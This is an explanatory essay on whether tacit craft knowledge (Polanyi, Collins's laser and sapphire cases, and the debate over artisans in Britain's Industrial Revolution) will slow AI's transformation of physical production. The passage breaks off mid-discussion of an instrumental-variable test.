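# Tacit craft knowledge as a limit on how fast AI transforms physical production

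## The question and the argument behind it

Tacit craft knowledge is the practical know-how that skilled workers use to make, run, adjust and repair things but have never put into words, and in some cases cannot. A machinist who can tell by sound that a cutting tool has gone dull has this kind of knowledge. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that tacit knowledge will limit how fast even very capable AI can transform factories, mines and chip plants. In their view, AI would need time either to obtain the know-how from the people who have it or to find a way to do without it. The argument draws on a debate in economic history about how far Britain's skilled artisans made the Industrial Revolution possible.

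AI's progress by late 2026 has been lopsided, which makes the argument interesting. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that month, Europa Press reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) that Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's own code.

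Factories, building sites and repair shops, meanwhile, still depend on human workers, and some cannot find enough of them. In September 2026, the head of Google's data-centre work said the United States had "hundreds of thousands" of open skilled-trade jobs (Fore, 2026, *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*). Spending on AI adds to that demand, because building data centres takes electricians and plumbers.

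### Takeoff, and why physical production may lag

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the economy. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts, and estimates range from a few years to many decades.

The case for a short one rests on feedback. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the loop inside AI research. If doubling the research effort on AI algorithms at least doubles their quality, then each doubling of the number of digital researchers yields improvements that allow the number to double again, until the process meets some other limit. All of this can happen in software, on existing chips.

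A second loop would run through physical production. Once machines can build more machines without human workers, output can go back into building capacity and growth compounds. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this an industrial explosion. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates its pace from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder found that a fully automated economy using American production methods of 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year, while today's economy takes decades. In Binder's account, automation speeds up growth by removing the limit set by labour, since however cheap machines become, "you cannot manufacture new workers". The estimate assumes that machines can do the work, which Binder defends separately and the argument from tacit knowledge disputes.

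People who expect a fast takeoff often conflate the two loops. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, separates them. The first claim is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which Epoch AI finds plausible. The second is that a large enough population of such AIs could then build radically new technology within a couple of years. That assumes a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back, and Epoch AI objects that almost nobody has checked this for each technology. Epoch AI is thinking of nanotechnology and structures around stars, but the doubt about tacit knowledge applies to much more ordinary things, such as getting a new foundry to produce castings that don't crack.

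Physical production could lag behind cognitive work for reasons other than know-how. A failed casting uses up metal and a day of furnace time, whereas a failed attempt at a proof uses up some computing time, and metal takes just as long to cool however clever the engineer is. Regulatory approval also takes time, and there are very few robots to begin with. Binder calculated that if AI able to do human cognitive work arrived today, electricity generation would still need about four years to double.

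Know-how slows takeoff only where acquiring it takes longer than the construction that would be going on anyway. If the robots and power stations take five years to build, and AI can pick up the know-how during those five years, the know-how adds no delay.

### What makes something a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input so scarce and hard to replace that adding more of the other inputs raises output only a little. Many useful inputs, and many expensive ones, are not bottlenecks.

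In an invented mill town, one fitter can keep ten looms running, so thirty fitters can keep three hundred running. If a mill owner buys three hundred more looms, they stand idle until more fitters arrive, which makes fitters the bottleneck. Neither lamp oil nor a good overseer is a bottleneck. If the price of oil triples, the owner pays it and the town weaves about as much cloth as before. A good overseer may raise output by a tenth, but the looms run without one. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

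Real cases are harder to classify. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, reported in June that shortages of skilled labour could slow the building of data centres despite billions in funding, which sounds like the fitters, a bottleneck. But Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, found that the same projects were driving up wages in the skilled trades and raising building costs for homes and other businesses. That looks more like the lamp oil, an expensive input, at least for a technology company rich enough to outbid a housebuilder. Both descriptions are probably right, because any one wealthy buyer can get electricians by paying more, but the country as a whole is short of them until it trains more.

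A small share of the workforce can also be a bottleneck, as the fitters were in the mill town. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, Binder sorted tasks by whether an economy devoted to physical production would need them and what they would require. More than half either would not be needed or could be done by a remote worker with no body, and about a third need movement and manual dexterity. Installation, maintenance and repair, which Binder rates among the hardest tasks to automate, make up only about 6% of the labour.

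Binder answers that if humans must still handle one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because people freed from the other nineteen tasks can take over the one that is left. The arithmetic is right, and the argument works well if the economy is short of workers in general. But a redundant bookkeeper who could start unskilled work immediately can't work as a millwright (a builder and repairer of mill machinery) until he or she has learned the trade. The two sides disagree about how long that learning takes and whether AI can shorten it or make it unnecessary.

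### The Industrial Revolution in brief

The historical half of the argument concerns Britain between about 1760 and 1830. Inventors mechanised cotton spinning, first with devices such as the spinning jenny and the water frame, and production moved from cottages into mills. Ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke, a fuel made from coal, and iron became cheap enough to build machines from. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines since early in the eighteenth century. James Watt's improvements made them far more economical with fuel, and by the end of the period they drove many of the mills.

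The Industrial Revolution was slower than its name suggests, and even a famous machine can take decades to have a visible effect on a nation's output. An IMF article (2025) compares steam's early effect on productivity with that of computers and communications technology, and finds that the computer-age gains were unprecedented in speed and size.

Comparisons between AI and the Industrial Revolution usually focus on the workers whom machines displaced, as Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* does. The argument about tacit knowledge is about the metalworkers, millwrights, clockmakers and toolmakers who built and maintained the machines. Some economic historians think their skill was necessary for the Industrial Revolution.

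*Explosive growth from substitution* supports an opposing reading of the same events, in which the period's growth plausibly came from technology that let producers substitute other things for land, the traditional constraint on production. Coal, for example, gave heat that would otherwise have needed woodland. If the land constraint was overcome this way, without adding land, a shortage of craft knowledge might also end without anyone training more craftsmen.

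### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. New production technology works at scale only when people with practical know-how build, adapt and repair it.
2. The supply of such people grows slowly.
3. Their know-how passes mainly from person to person.
4. AI can neither acquire that know-how nor replace it quickly.

It follows that AI transforms physical production more slowly than its ability at cognitive work would suggest. It also follows that the people who hold the know-how gain leverage, because they can obtain concessions by withholding it from others who need it and cannot soon replace it.

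All four premises are claims about speed or degree, so the argument can at most establish a delay, and someone who accepts them all could still think the delay trivial. The premises also support one another. If people acquire know-how mainly by working beside someone who has it, that helps explain why the supply of skilled people grows slowly, and why an AI that has read every manual might still lack what the manuals leave out.

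Premise 1 would fail if new machines worked more or less as delivered, or if ordinary workers could fix them by following instructions. It would also fail if engineers could design machines that don't require the skill. Binder points to repair by replacement, in which a worker or robot swaps a failed module for another, as airlines and data centres already do. A defender of the premise will ask who makes the modules and who gets the module factory working. The journalist Timothy B. Lee raises a similar concern in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, suggesting that restarting chip plants might take decades if every employee of the industry vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained.

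Premise 2 is false only if people can learn these trades much faster than they customarily do. A seven-year apprenticeship might consist of two years of learning and five of cheap labour for the master. Or there might be a large reserve of people who already have most of the skill and would be drawn in by higher pay. In either case the shortage would be real, but it would end within a few years of someone deciding to pay for the training or the higher wages.

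Premise 3 fails if documents or the machines themselves carry enough of the know-how. A buyer who takes an engine apart, for example, learns something without meeting its maker. The economist Talamas states the opposing view in a set of lecture slides, saying that hard-to-codify knowledge sits in individuals, is hard to transfer, and is useful only for as many hours as its holder can work. Binder doubts that the text and video used to train AI lack as much as people assume. If the premise failed, much of the argument would fail too, because schools could teach the trades from books that AI had already read.

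Premise 4 claims that AI can neither acquire the know-how nor replace it, so it fails if either claim is false. The usual argument for the premise starts from how developers train AI models. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* argues that a system built from documented data cannot capture undocumented knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes a similar point from the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that much of what an organisation knows is tacit and is not in a form that a model could learn from passively.

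The word "passively" matters there, because a machine might learn a craft as an apprentice does, by copying a skilled person and then by trial and error. Roboticists already record people steering a robot through a task and train a model to reproduce what they did, a method known as imitation learning. Binder further argues that remote office work is also full of tacit knowledge, so an AI able to do all of it must already be good at acquiring such knowledge. Operators could then copy what one system learned to any number of machines, which no master craftsman can do with an apprentice. Talamas calls uncodified knowledge a major economic bottleneck and credits AI with letting machines get past it.

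Even if AI never learns the craft, the premise would fail if AI could direct unskilled people through skilled work, watching by camera and instructing them through an earpiece, or if it could reorganise production so that the craft no longer mattered. The second possibility resembles the story about land and coal.

Scarce skill raises a fitter's pay, but the conclusion about leverage also requires that the fitter can credibly refuse to work and that the employer cannot wait. A hundred thousand fitters who have never met may have less leverage than one firm that employs the only people able to run a certain machine. Binder considers the same question for governments, which have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers and have answered to them partly for that reason. Full automation would end that need. If the four premises hold, mechanics and toolmakers would remain necessary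 for longer than lawyers or programmers.

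## What tacit craft knowledge is and why it stays unwritten

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his slogan that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of cyclists, who know how to stay upright but usually can't say how, and may have a completely wrong theory of it without riding any worse. People also recognise faces without being able to say how. British police of the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the result was still only one clue among others. Medical students learn symptoms from textbooks, but Polanyi thought this knowledge was useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside.

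Polanyi argued that skilled people can say little about how they do what they do because they rely on many small movements and cues without attending to them. Batters, for example, rely on the bat but watch the ball, and they miss if they look at the bat. An observer can identify some of these movements, which helps in training. But a learner who has practised each movement separately must still discover how to combine them, which no instruction teaches.

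Polanyi's claim is about what skilled people can tell others about their own skill. Someone else may still find out how the skill works, as Polanyi accepted in the case of cycling, and write it down. Economists use the term "codification" for putting know-how into a form, such as a manual, a drawing or a computer program, that others can use without its holder. How far know-how can be codified depends on why it was unwritten.

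### Three reasons why know-how stays unwritten

The sociologist Harry Collins has researched tacit knowledge since the 1970s, mostly by studying physicists. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". People who have it could explain it but haven't, either because they are keeping it secret or because it hasn't occurred to them that anyone needs to be told. A joiner who has worked for years with a saw that pulls to the left may forget to mention it to a new assistant. The assistant can find out by asking, but only if they know what to ask. Otherwise they have to watch the joiner work, and may still miss it.

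Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. The person who has it can't explain it, but an outsider might be able to. Polanyi, for example, published a formula showing that a rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. No human can ride by calculating that radius, and people learn by practice instead. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Collins's comment that a robot with much faster reactions might be able to ride that way.

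Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living or working in that group. Cycling in traffic requires some, because a cyclist has to know how drivers in that town expect cyclists to behave. So does speaking a language, which keeps changing as people use it. Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes Collins's remark that individuals only "borrow" such knowledge. Collins can foresee no way to get it except by being a member of the group, though he allows that some genius may one day explain it scientifically.

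Any real craft mixes the three kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge, because it depends on what other people accept.

### The laser that nobody built from the papers

Collins came to tacit knowledge by studying a laser, and had not heard of Polanyi until a referee supplied the term. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built a TEA laser could build another of the simpler type in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one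 or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the written sources included unpublished drafts and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all dealt directly with a laboratory whose laser worked. They visited it, telephoned it or had someone work there, and often had to go back after a first attempt failed. The person helping them also had to have built the laser. Physicists twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built it, and failed both times.

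The papers left things out for different reasons. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that people at the time thought insignificant. In another case the instructions were stricter than necessary. The laboratory that supplied them gave equations for the curved electrodes, and the impression that the shape had to be very exact, and one British laboratory could not machine them. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

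Collins later wrote that much of this knowledge was relational, so the case doesn't show that it couldn't be written down. By 1974 a journal had published an article with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American group was building from it, though they telephoned the authors first to check the tolerances. Collins had also chosen a new device, which few people had been trained to build, and he thought this made it an unusually good illustration of the point. Even so, competent physicists who had the literature failed to build a cheap device that took a few days once you knew how.

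### Twenty years and three weeks

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later and much longer case, in which physicists in Moscow reported a measurement some twenty years before anyone in the West could repeat it. They were measuring a crystal's quality factor, or Q, which indicates how long the crystal keeps ringing once it is set vibrating. Builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. The Moscow group reported up to 400 million for sapphire, and no Western laboratory could get to 100 million.

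Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week, but the Glasgow group still failed. They spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging a crystal he had left them, before he checked the Moscow notebooks and told them the crystal was worse than he had said. They had kept trying because working beside him had led them to trust him. In the summer of 1999 he returned with another crystal, and after another week they measured a quality factor above 100 million.

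Collins recorded what they had learned. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and any energy it loses to the thread lowers the reading. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire, and kept the thread very short. He pumped air out of the chamber for half as long on trial runs so that he could do more of them, and he made tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result. He also greased the thread. A book by the Moscow group had mentioned pork fat, but nobody could say how much to use, and Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear instead. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin.

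Most of that would fit on a sheet of paper, and Collins has more or less written it. The grease is harder to describe in writing, since a Glasgow physicist judged it by the look of the band that the thread left on the crystal. The twenty years overstate how long such know-how takes to pass on. Collins attributes only part of the delay to tacit knowledge, and the Cold War had kept the two sides apart. Once they were in contact, the transfer took about three weeks of shared work spread over a year, with many failures in between. A Glasgow physicist then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, and an Australian group reported that it had succeeded independently with tungsten wire.

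### What people mistake for tacit knowledge

The hundreds of thousands of unfilled trade jobs in the United States don't by themselves show that tacit knowledge is scarce. Electricians, for example, learn a good deal from wiring codes and manuals. Even if the manuals contained everything electricians need to know, training would still take time, so there could still be too few electricians for the data centres.

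Collins also distinguishes tacit knowledge from hand-eye coordination and equipment. A jeweller with a tremor may know exactly how to set a stone but be unable to do it. Similarly, a robot with a clumsy gripper would need a better gripper rather than better instruction. Dexterity is hard to separate from somatic knowledge, though, because practice improves both.

Trade secrets are hard to classify. Collins counts them as relational tacit knowledge, and a trick that a mechanic keeps to herself is unwritten, but a glaze recipe locked in a safe is already on paper. Both holders could share what they know but choose not to, so money or a court order may get the secret out, whereas paying a cyclist won't enable him to explain how he balances.

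Often nobody has the knowledge at all. If no one logged the humidity in a paint shop, no one knows whether humidity caused last month's blisters. The shop needs a humidity sensor, because interviewing the painters won't help much.

Organisations also have know-how that no single employee has. Piore's *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate* describes software projects whose members each work on a separate piece and somehow come to share a picture of the whole. It also describes construction crews in Qatar who shared no language and kept each other from falling off high scaffolding by moving together. Some of an organisation's know-how is in its written procedures. The rest resembles Collins's collective knowledge on a small scale, and a rival can't get it by hiring one member of the crew. The rival would have to hire the whole crew, or let a new one work together long enough to develop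 its own.

### Two hard cases

Suppose an ironworker can tell when to pour molten metal by looking at it, much as Polanyi's doctor recognises a disease. If asked how, the ironworker may mention the colour and the way the surface moves, but an apprentice who has heard this still can't do it without practice.

A plant manager who only wants good castings may not need anyone to explain how the ironworker judges the metal by eye. Instruments can measure its temperature and composition, and where they are good enough, they make the ironworker's eye unnecessary. If the eye picks up something the instruments miss, a camera could record several thousand pours, and the foundry could note which castings later cracked. Neither method would show how much porosity a particular customer will accept, which the ironworker knows from years in the trade. That knowledge is collective, like the baker's judgement.

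A technician in a chip plant who knows which setting stops one particular machine from failing looks like an easier case. Piore has watched how factories come to depend on such people. Engineers or the vendor install a new machine and run it at first, then gradually hand it over to workers with less schooling. Those workers come to understand it in their own way, often alter it to make it easier to run, and have great trouble saying what they do. Yet this technician's knowledge might fit in a single sentence, such as "lower the pressure slightly after every cleaning". Such knowledge is relational, and a colleague could get it by asking. But nobody knows to ask, and thousands of such details may be spread among hundreds of people in a plant.

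The technician could also be wrong about what works. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises this difficulty about the TEA laser. Early builders copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that its length mattered, and it is odd to call that knowledge when nobody had it. Similarly, a technician who lowers the pressure may also let the machine warm up for longer, and the longer warm-up may be what prevents the failure. Someone who asked the technician would then get the wrong answer, but might find the right one by watching the work or by checking a log of every adjustment and failure, if it included the warm-up time.

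### Too long to write down, or impossible?

Collins holds that people could in principle make both relational and somatic knowledge explicit. Cheng (2026) disagrees about somatic knowledge in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, a paper mainly about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a master butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, which depended on the wrist angle before that. Because these factors all affect one another continuously, Cheng concludes that no manual of if-then rules, however long, could capture the skill. As evidence, Cheng cites expert systems, programs of the 1980s that used rules drawn from interviews with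 experts. They worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general method.

The argument works well against if-then rules, but people can write knowledge down in other forms. Polanyi's bicycle formula relates three continuously changing quantities in one line, and engineers often write down systems of coupled equations. The weakness of past expert systems also doesn't show that no set of rules could do better. Cheng offers trained neural networks as the alternative to rules, but a trained network is a long file of numbers plus instructions for doing arithmetic with them. Nobody could learn to carve an ox by reading such a file, but a second machine can run it. Somatic skill therefore seems possible to write down, but the written version would be too long, and the skill too fast, for people to work from the text.

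*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins has changed the subject here, because whether a robot can ride by formula is a fact about the task and leaves the human rider's knowledge as tacit as before. That seems right as philosophy, but the speed of industrial change depends on whether a machine can do the task, since an employer with such a machine no longer needs the rider.

Collective knowledge is harder to write down. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured something close to it. They trained models to predict people's verdicts in 42 tasks of judging texts, such as whether a paper won a prize or a software project accepted a proposed change. In every field, models limited to automatic checks and criteria stated in words predicted less accurately than models that also learned directly from the texts.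 Stated criteria and checks captured at least 85% of people's preferences in law, journalism, mathematics and coding, but less in creative writing and peer review. The gap tended to grow with the number of judges.

The result fits Collins's view that a group's shared standards are the hardest thing to write out, although Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge, and none of the tasks involves making anything by hand. The result also suggests that in many fields people could write out most of these standards.

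### Learning without being told

The dispute mattered a great deal when programmers had to spell out every step. They could automate much of bookkeeping, whose rules people can state, but not tasks that people can do but can't explain. The economist David Autor named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox in 2014. Piore reads Autor as arguing that only humans can generate and maintain tacit knowledge and that machines will never completely replace this ability. Piore calls that conclusion premature. He also objects that economists break jobs into separate tasks and so miss the knowledge of how the tasks fit together.

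Machines that learn from examples avoid the paradox because nobody has to state the rule. A neural network repeatedly makes a guess, receives a signal about whether the guess was better than others, and adjusts its internal weights. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, considers this much closer to the way people absorb a culture than the old method of interviewing experts. The Brookings objection that AI can't use what nobody has put into words held for expert systems, but neural networks learned face recognition, Polanyi's own example, from labelled photographs without anyone explaining how people tell faces apart. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies.

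The obstacle then becomes a lack of examples. To teach a machine a bodily skill, engineers need some measure of success and recordings that may have to capture touch as well as sight. This is one reason roboticists collect demonstrations. For a fact peculiar to one machine, an AI system would do better to ask the technician than to learn from examples, because the machine may have failed only a handful of times.

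Group knowledge is harder to record. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that scientists at the frontier form their judgements largely in conversation within closed groups, and these conversations are missing from the written text that models are trained on. Physicists once told Collins they would ignore a professionally written paper on gravitational waves because, among other reasons, they had never heard of the journal or the author, and it read like a typical cranky attack on relativity. An outsider with only the paper would have had much less reason to doubt it.

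Workshop talk about which supplier's steel to avoid is similar. Part of the problem is access, which a firm could provide by letting an AI system listen in the workshop if the workers agreed. It is less clear whether listening would make the system one of the group. Collins accepts that systems that understand speech and recognise objects well enough might acquire the equivalent of what a child first learns from its family.

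## Did the Industrial Revolution depend on skilled artisans?

In 1765, while trying to build his improved steam engine, James Watt told his partner John Roebuck that the main hindrance was always "smith-work", the forging and fitting of metal parts. Watt knew how the engine should work but had trouble finding workmen who could assemble such a complicated machine. The cylinder of the experimental engine he built in Scotland in 1768 was flimsy and fitted badly.

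Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) quote Watt's complaint in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* to support their argument that Britain led largely because it already had an unusual number of people who could do such work, among them watchmakers, toolmakers, millwrights and foundrymen. Other countries had talented inventors too. Around 1750, Jacques de Vaucanson invented a lathe in France with a slide rest, which holds the cutting tool steady. He did this forty years before anyone in Britain or America, but nobody in France developed the invention.

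This thesis includes premise 1, that new production technology works at scale only when people with practical know-how build, adapt and repair it. It also offers an explanation of why Britain industrialized first. Premise 1 could be true even if Britain led for some other reason, such as cheap coal. Most rival explanations of the Industrial Revolution concern Britain's lead and don't contradict premise 1.

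### How simple were the machines?

A direct objection to premise 1 is that the early machines were too simple to need much skill. The usual example is the spinning jenny, James Hargreaves's hand-powered machine for spinning several threads at once, which any competent local carpenter could build. The economic historian Robert Allen calls it "not rocket science". The historian of technology Donald Cardwell wrote that the new textile machines used no principles or materials "that would have puzzled Archimedes".

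Kelly and colleagues accept this for the jenny but not for the machines that followed. Richard Arkwright's water frame had metal rollers, spindles and gears that had to mesh. The Manchester cotton spinner John Kennedy recalled in 1815 that once the frame appeared, mill owners began to want "a higher class of mechanics", such as watchmakers and instrument makers. Insurers listed a mill's water wheels and shafts as "millwright's work" and its machines as "clockmaker's work". One firm insured its mill in 1799 for £2,950, of which £950 was for clockmaker's work. By 1791 the engineer John Rennie was complaining that the cotton trade had taken so many of London's clockmakers and instrument makers that scarcely enough were left for ordinary business.

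Samuel Crompton's mule, which spun fine yarn, is a mixed case. Crompton had taught himself mechanics, and his first mule was a small wooden machine with 20 or 30 spindles. Henry Stones, a mechanic from Horwich in Lancashire, turned it into an iron one, and within a few years a mule driven by water power could work 400 spindles. A man with no training could invent the mule and build a small one, but it took a mechanic to make it a factory machine. Premise 1 is about production at scale, so a simple prototype doesn't count against it.

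Steam engines needed skilled metalworkers from the start. Thomas Newcomen had the idea for his engine before 1710 but couldn't get it to pump mines until about 1712, when workmen near Birmingham helped him make the valves. James Watt also succeeded only after moving to Matthew Boulton's metal works in Birmingham in 1774 and obtaining accurately made cylinders from the ironmaster John Wilkinson. Even then, bad castings were the most common reason early Watt engines ran poorly.

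The boilers were also bad until the middle of the nineteenth century. Makers riveted them together from small iron plates, and many leaked so much that operators had to keep adding oatmeal or dung to seal them. Some boilers killed people, but owners kept buying engines, so poor workmanship didn't always stop a machine from spreading.

The skill needed therefore varied from machine to machine. A commenter on Davis Kedrosky's *The Last Crusade Fighting for the Holy Land of Industrialism* (2022), a review of Kelly and colleagues' paper, had researched the threshing machine and suggests one reason. A loom does delicate work with little force, and a flour mill uses a lot of force but isn't delicate. Threshing needs both force and delicacy, so a threshing machine wasn't reliable enough to be worth using until people could make its parts well. If that is right, premise 1 was true of water frames,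 steam engines and threshing machines, but false or nearly false of the jenny.

### Inventors, tweakers and implementers

The word "artisan" covers people who did quite different work. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) distinguish three groups. Inventors made the breakthroughs. Tweakers fixed flaws in inventions and adapted them to new uses. Implementers built, installed, ran and maintained the equipment, which took considerable skill but no originality. At Watt's works, William Murdoch was both a tweaker and an inventor, while the fitters who assembled the engines were implementers who had apprenticed for many years.

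Meisenzahl and Mokyr think Britain's advantage came from its tweakers and implementers, whom they place in the most skilled 3 to 5% of the workforce. Without such people, an inventor produces curiosities, as Leonardo da Vinci did. But Meisenzahl and Mokyr don't think artisans could have brought about the Industrial Revolution alone. Europe had had sophisticated craftsmen since the late Middle Ages, and if their small improvements were enough, the Industrial Revolution should have come much earlier.

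Meisenzahl and Mokyr used biographical dictionaries and industry histories to compile a list of 759 mechanics and engineers born between 1660 and 1830. All were men except Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone. Of those whose education they could trace, two-thirds had served an apprenticeship and about a quarter had attended a university. About 40% of the full list never took out a patent, so counting patents leaves out much of the period's inventiveness.

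The sample covers tweakers better than implementers. It includes only people who made some improvement and left a record of it, which excludes a fitter who installed engines well for forty years without changing anything. Meisenzahl and Mokyr compare their sample to the tip of an iceberg. They also have no matching sample of French or German mechanics, so they can't use these 759 people to show that Britain had more or better mechanics.

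Meisenzahl and Mokyr could not trace the education of about four in five of the textile tweakers, who make up about a quarter of the sample, and they conclude that training of any kind mattered least in textiles. Arkwright had trained as a wigmaker, and Edmund Cartwright, who invented a power loom, was a clergyman. Yet Kelly and colleagues' main statistical evidence that skill mattered comes from textiles. Both findings could be true if almost anyone with persistence and luck could improve a textile machine but only mechanics could build hundreds of them. Arkwright relied on a clockmaker, John Kay, to make the finer parts of his first spinning frame, and an instrument maker lent the two men a smith and watch-tool maker for the heavier parts.

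### Skill and textiles in 41 counties

Kelly and colleagues tested their thesis by comparing English counties. In the mid-eighteenth century Gloucestershire, in the south-west, dominated the woollen industry. By 1851 it was a backwater, and the factories of West Yorkshire had taken its place. Much of the south also declined while the north industrialised, and northern wages rose from below southern levels to above them.

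Kelly and colleagues argue that as roads, rivers and canals improved, counties with poor land could buy food from elsewhere and specialise in manufacturing. Wages in these counties were low because their farming was poor. Some made nails or cheap cloth, work from which people learned little. Others made watches or cast iron, and so built up a stock of mechanics who could later make machines. The researchers therefore predicted that textile mills would go to counties with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill.

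For each of England's 41 counties, Kelly and colleagues took the share of men working in textiles in 1831 and the wages of farm labourers in the 1760s. Nobody had counted mechanics in the eighteenth century, so they used the 1851 census, which listed occupations by age. They measured each county's skill by the share of men in their sixties born there who were mechanics or toolmakers. These men would have started their apprenticeships around the late 1790s, under masters who had trained a generation earlier.

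In this 2020 version of the paper, skill, wages and access to markets together account for about 70% of the variation in textile employment between counties. The share of men working in textiles has an elasticity of about 2 with respect to skill and about −6 with respect to wages. The share would thus have been about a fifth larger in a county with 10% more mechanics, and over 40% smaller in one with wages 10% higher. Literacy, banks, booksellers, lawyers, water power and distance from coal added little to the explanation. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda reach the same conclusions about wages, skill and the other factors in the version they published in 2023.

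These numbers could be misleading if counties with many mechanics were better places for all industry. Kelly and colleagues therefore ran a placebo test on trades that had hardly mechanised by 1851, where mechanics should have made no difference. The table gives their estimates for 1851, when the figure for textiles was a little lower than in 1831.

| Men's employment in 1851 | Change in employment share with 1% more mechanics | Standard error |
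|---|---|---|
| Textiles | 1.66% | 0.38 |
| Metalworking | 0.15% | 0.14 |
| Garments | 0.13% | 0.11 |
| Woodworking | 0.04% | 0.15 |
| Shoes | 0.03% | 0.08 |
| Food | 0.03% | 0.07 |

Only the figure for textiles is clearly different from zero. The thesis predicts the lack of a clear relationship in garments, woodworking, shoes and food, and that lack makes it harder to argue that the number of mechanics was just a sign of general prosperity.

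Metalworking is a more awkward case, because it was one of the industries that the Industrial Revolution changed most. Its location depended on nearby coal and on being in Staffordshire, Warwickshire or Worcestershire, where people had worked metal since at least the sixteenth century. Kelly and colleagues reply that metalworking still relied on old skills of forging and smelting, which a count of mechanics doesn't measure. They may well be right, but the three counties had other things in common too, and the test can't separate the effects of those from the effect of old skills.

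Watchmakers raise a similar problem. They appear throughout the history of the early cotton machines, but the number of elderly watchmakers in a county in 1851 hardly helps predict its textile employment. Kelly and colleagues answer that people changed trades quickly, so a man who had learned from a watch-tool maker might be building industrial machines by 1851. The census can't confirm this because it records only his occupation in that year.

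The numbers of men are also very small. According to Mokyr (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, the 1851 census found 2,680 mechanics and 1,539 toolmakers over sixty in England and Wales, roughly 80 per county. From this, Mokyr estimates there were around 8,000 such men in their youth. A group that small could still have been a bottleneck, like the fitters in the mill town. But when a county's score depends on a few dozen old men, some of the differences between counties are bound to be due to chance.

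### Did the mechanics come before the mills?

The measure of skill has a more serious weakness because it dates from the late 1790s, when Arkwright's mills had been running for over twenty years. A boy in Lancashire might have become a mechanic because there were already cotton machines to look after, in which case textiles would have produced the skill.

Kelly and colleagues try to deal with this by using an instrument, which must affect how many mechanics a county had but have no other connection with its later textile employment. They chose the fee that families paid to apprentice a boy to a watchmaker between 1750 and 1780. The fee should have been low where many skilled masters competed for apprentices, and counties with low fees did later have more mechanics. When Kelly and colleagues used only the part of the skill measure that the fee predicted, skill still mattered, and the elasticity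 rose from about 2.1 to 3.2.

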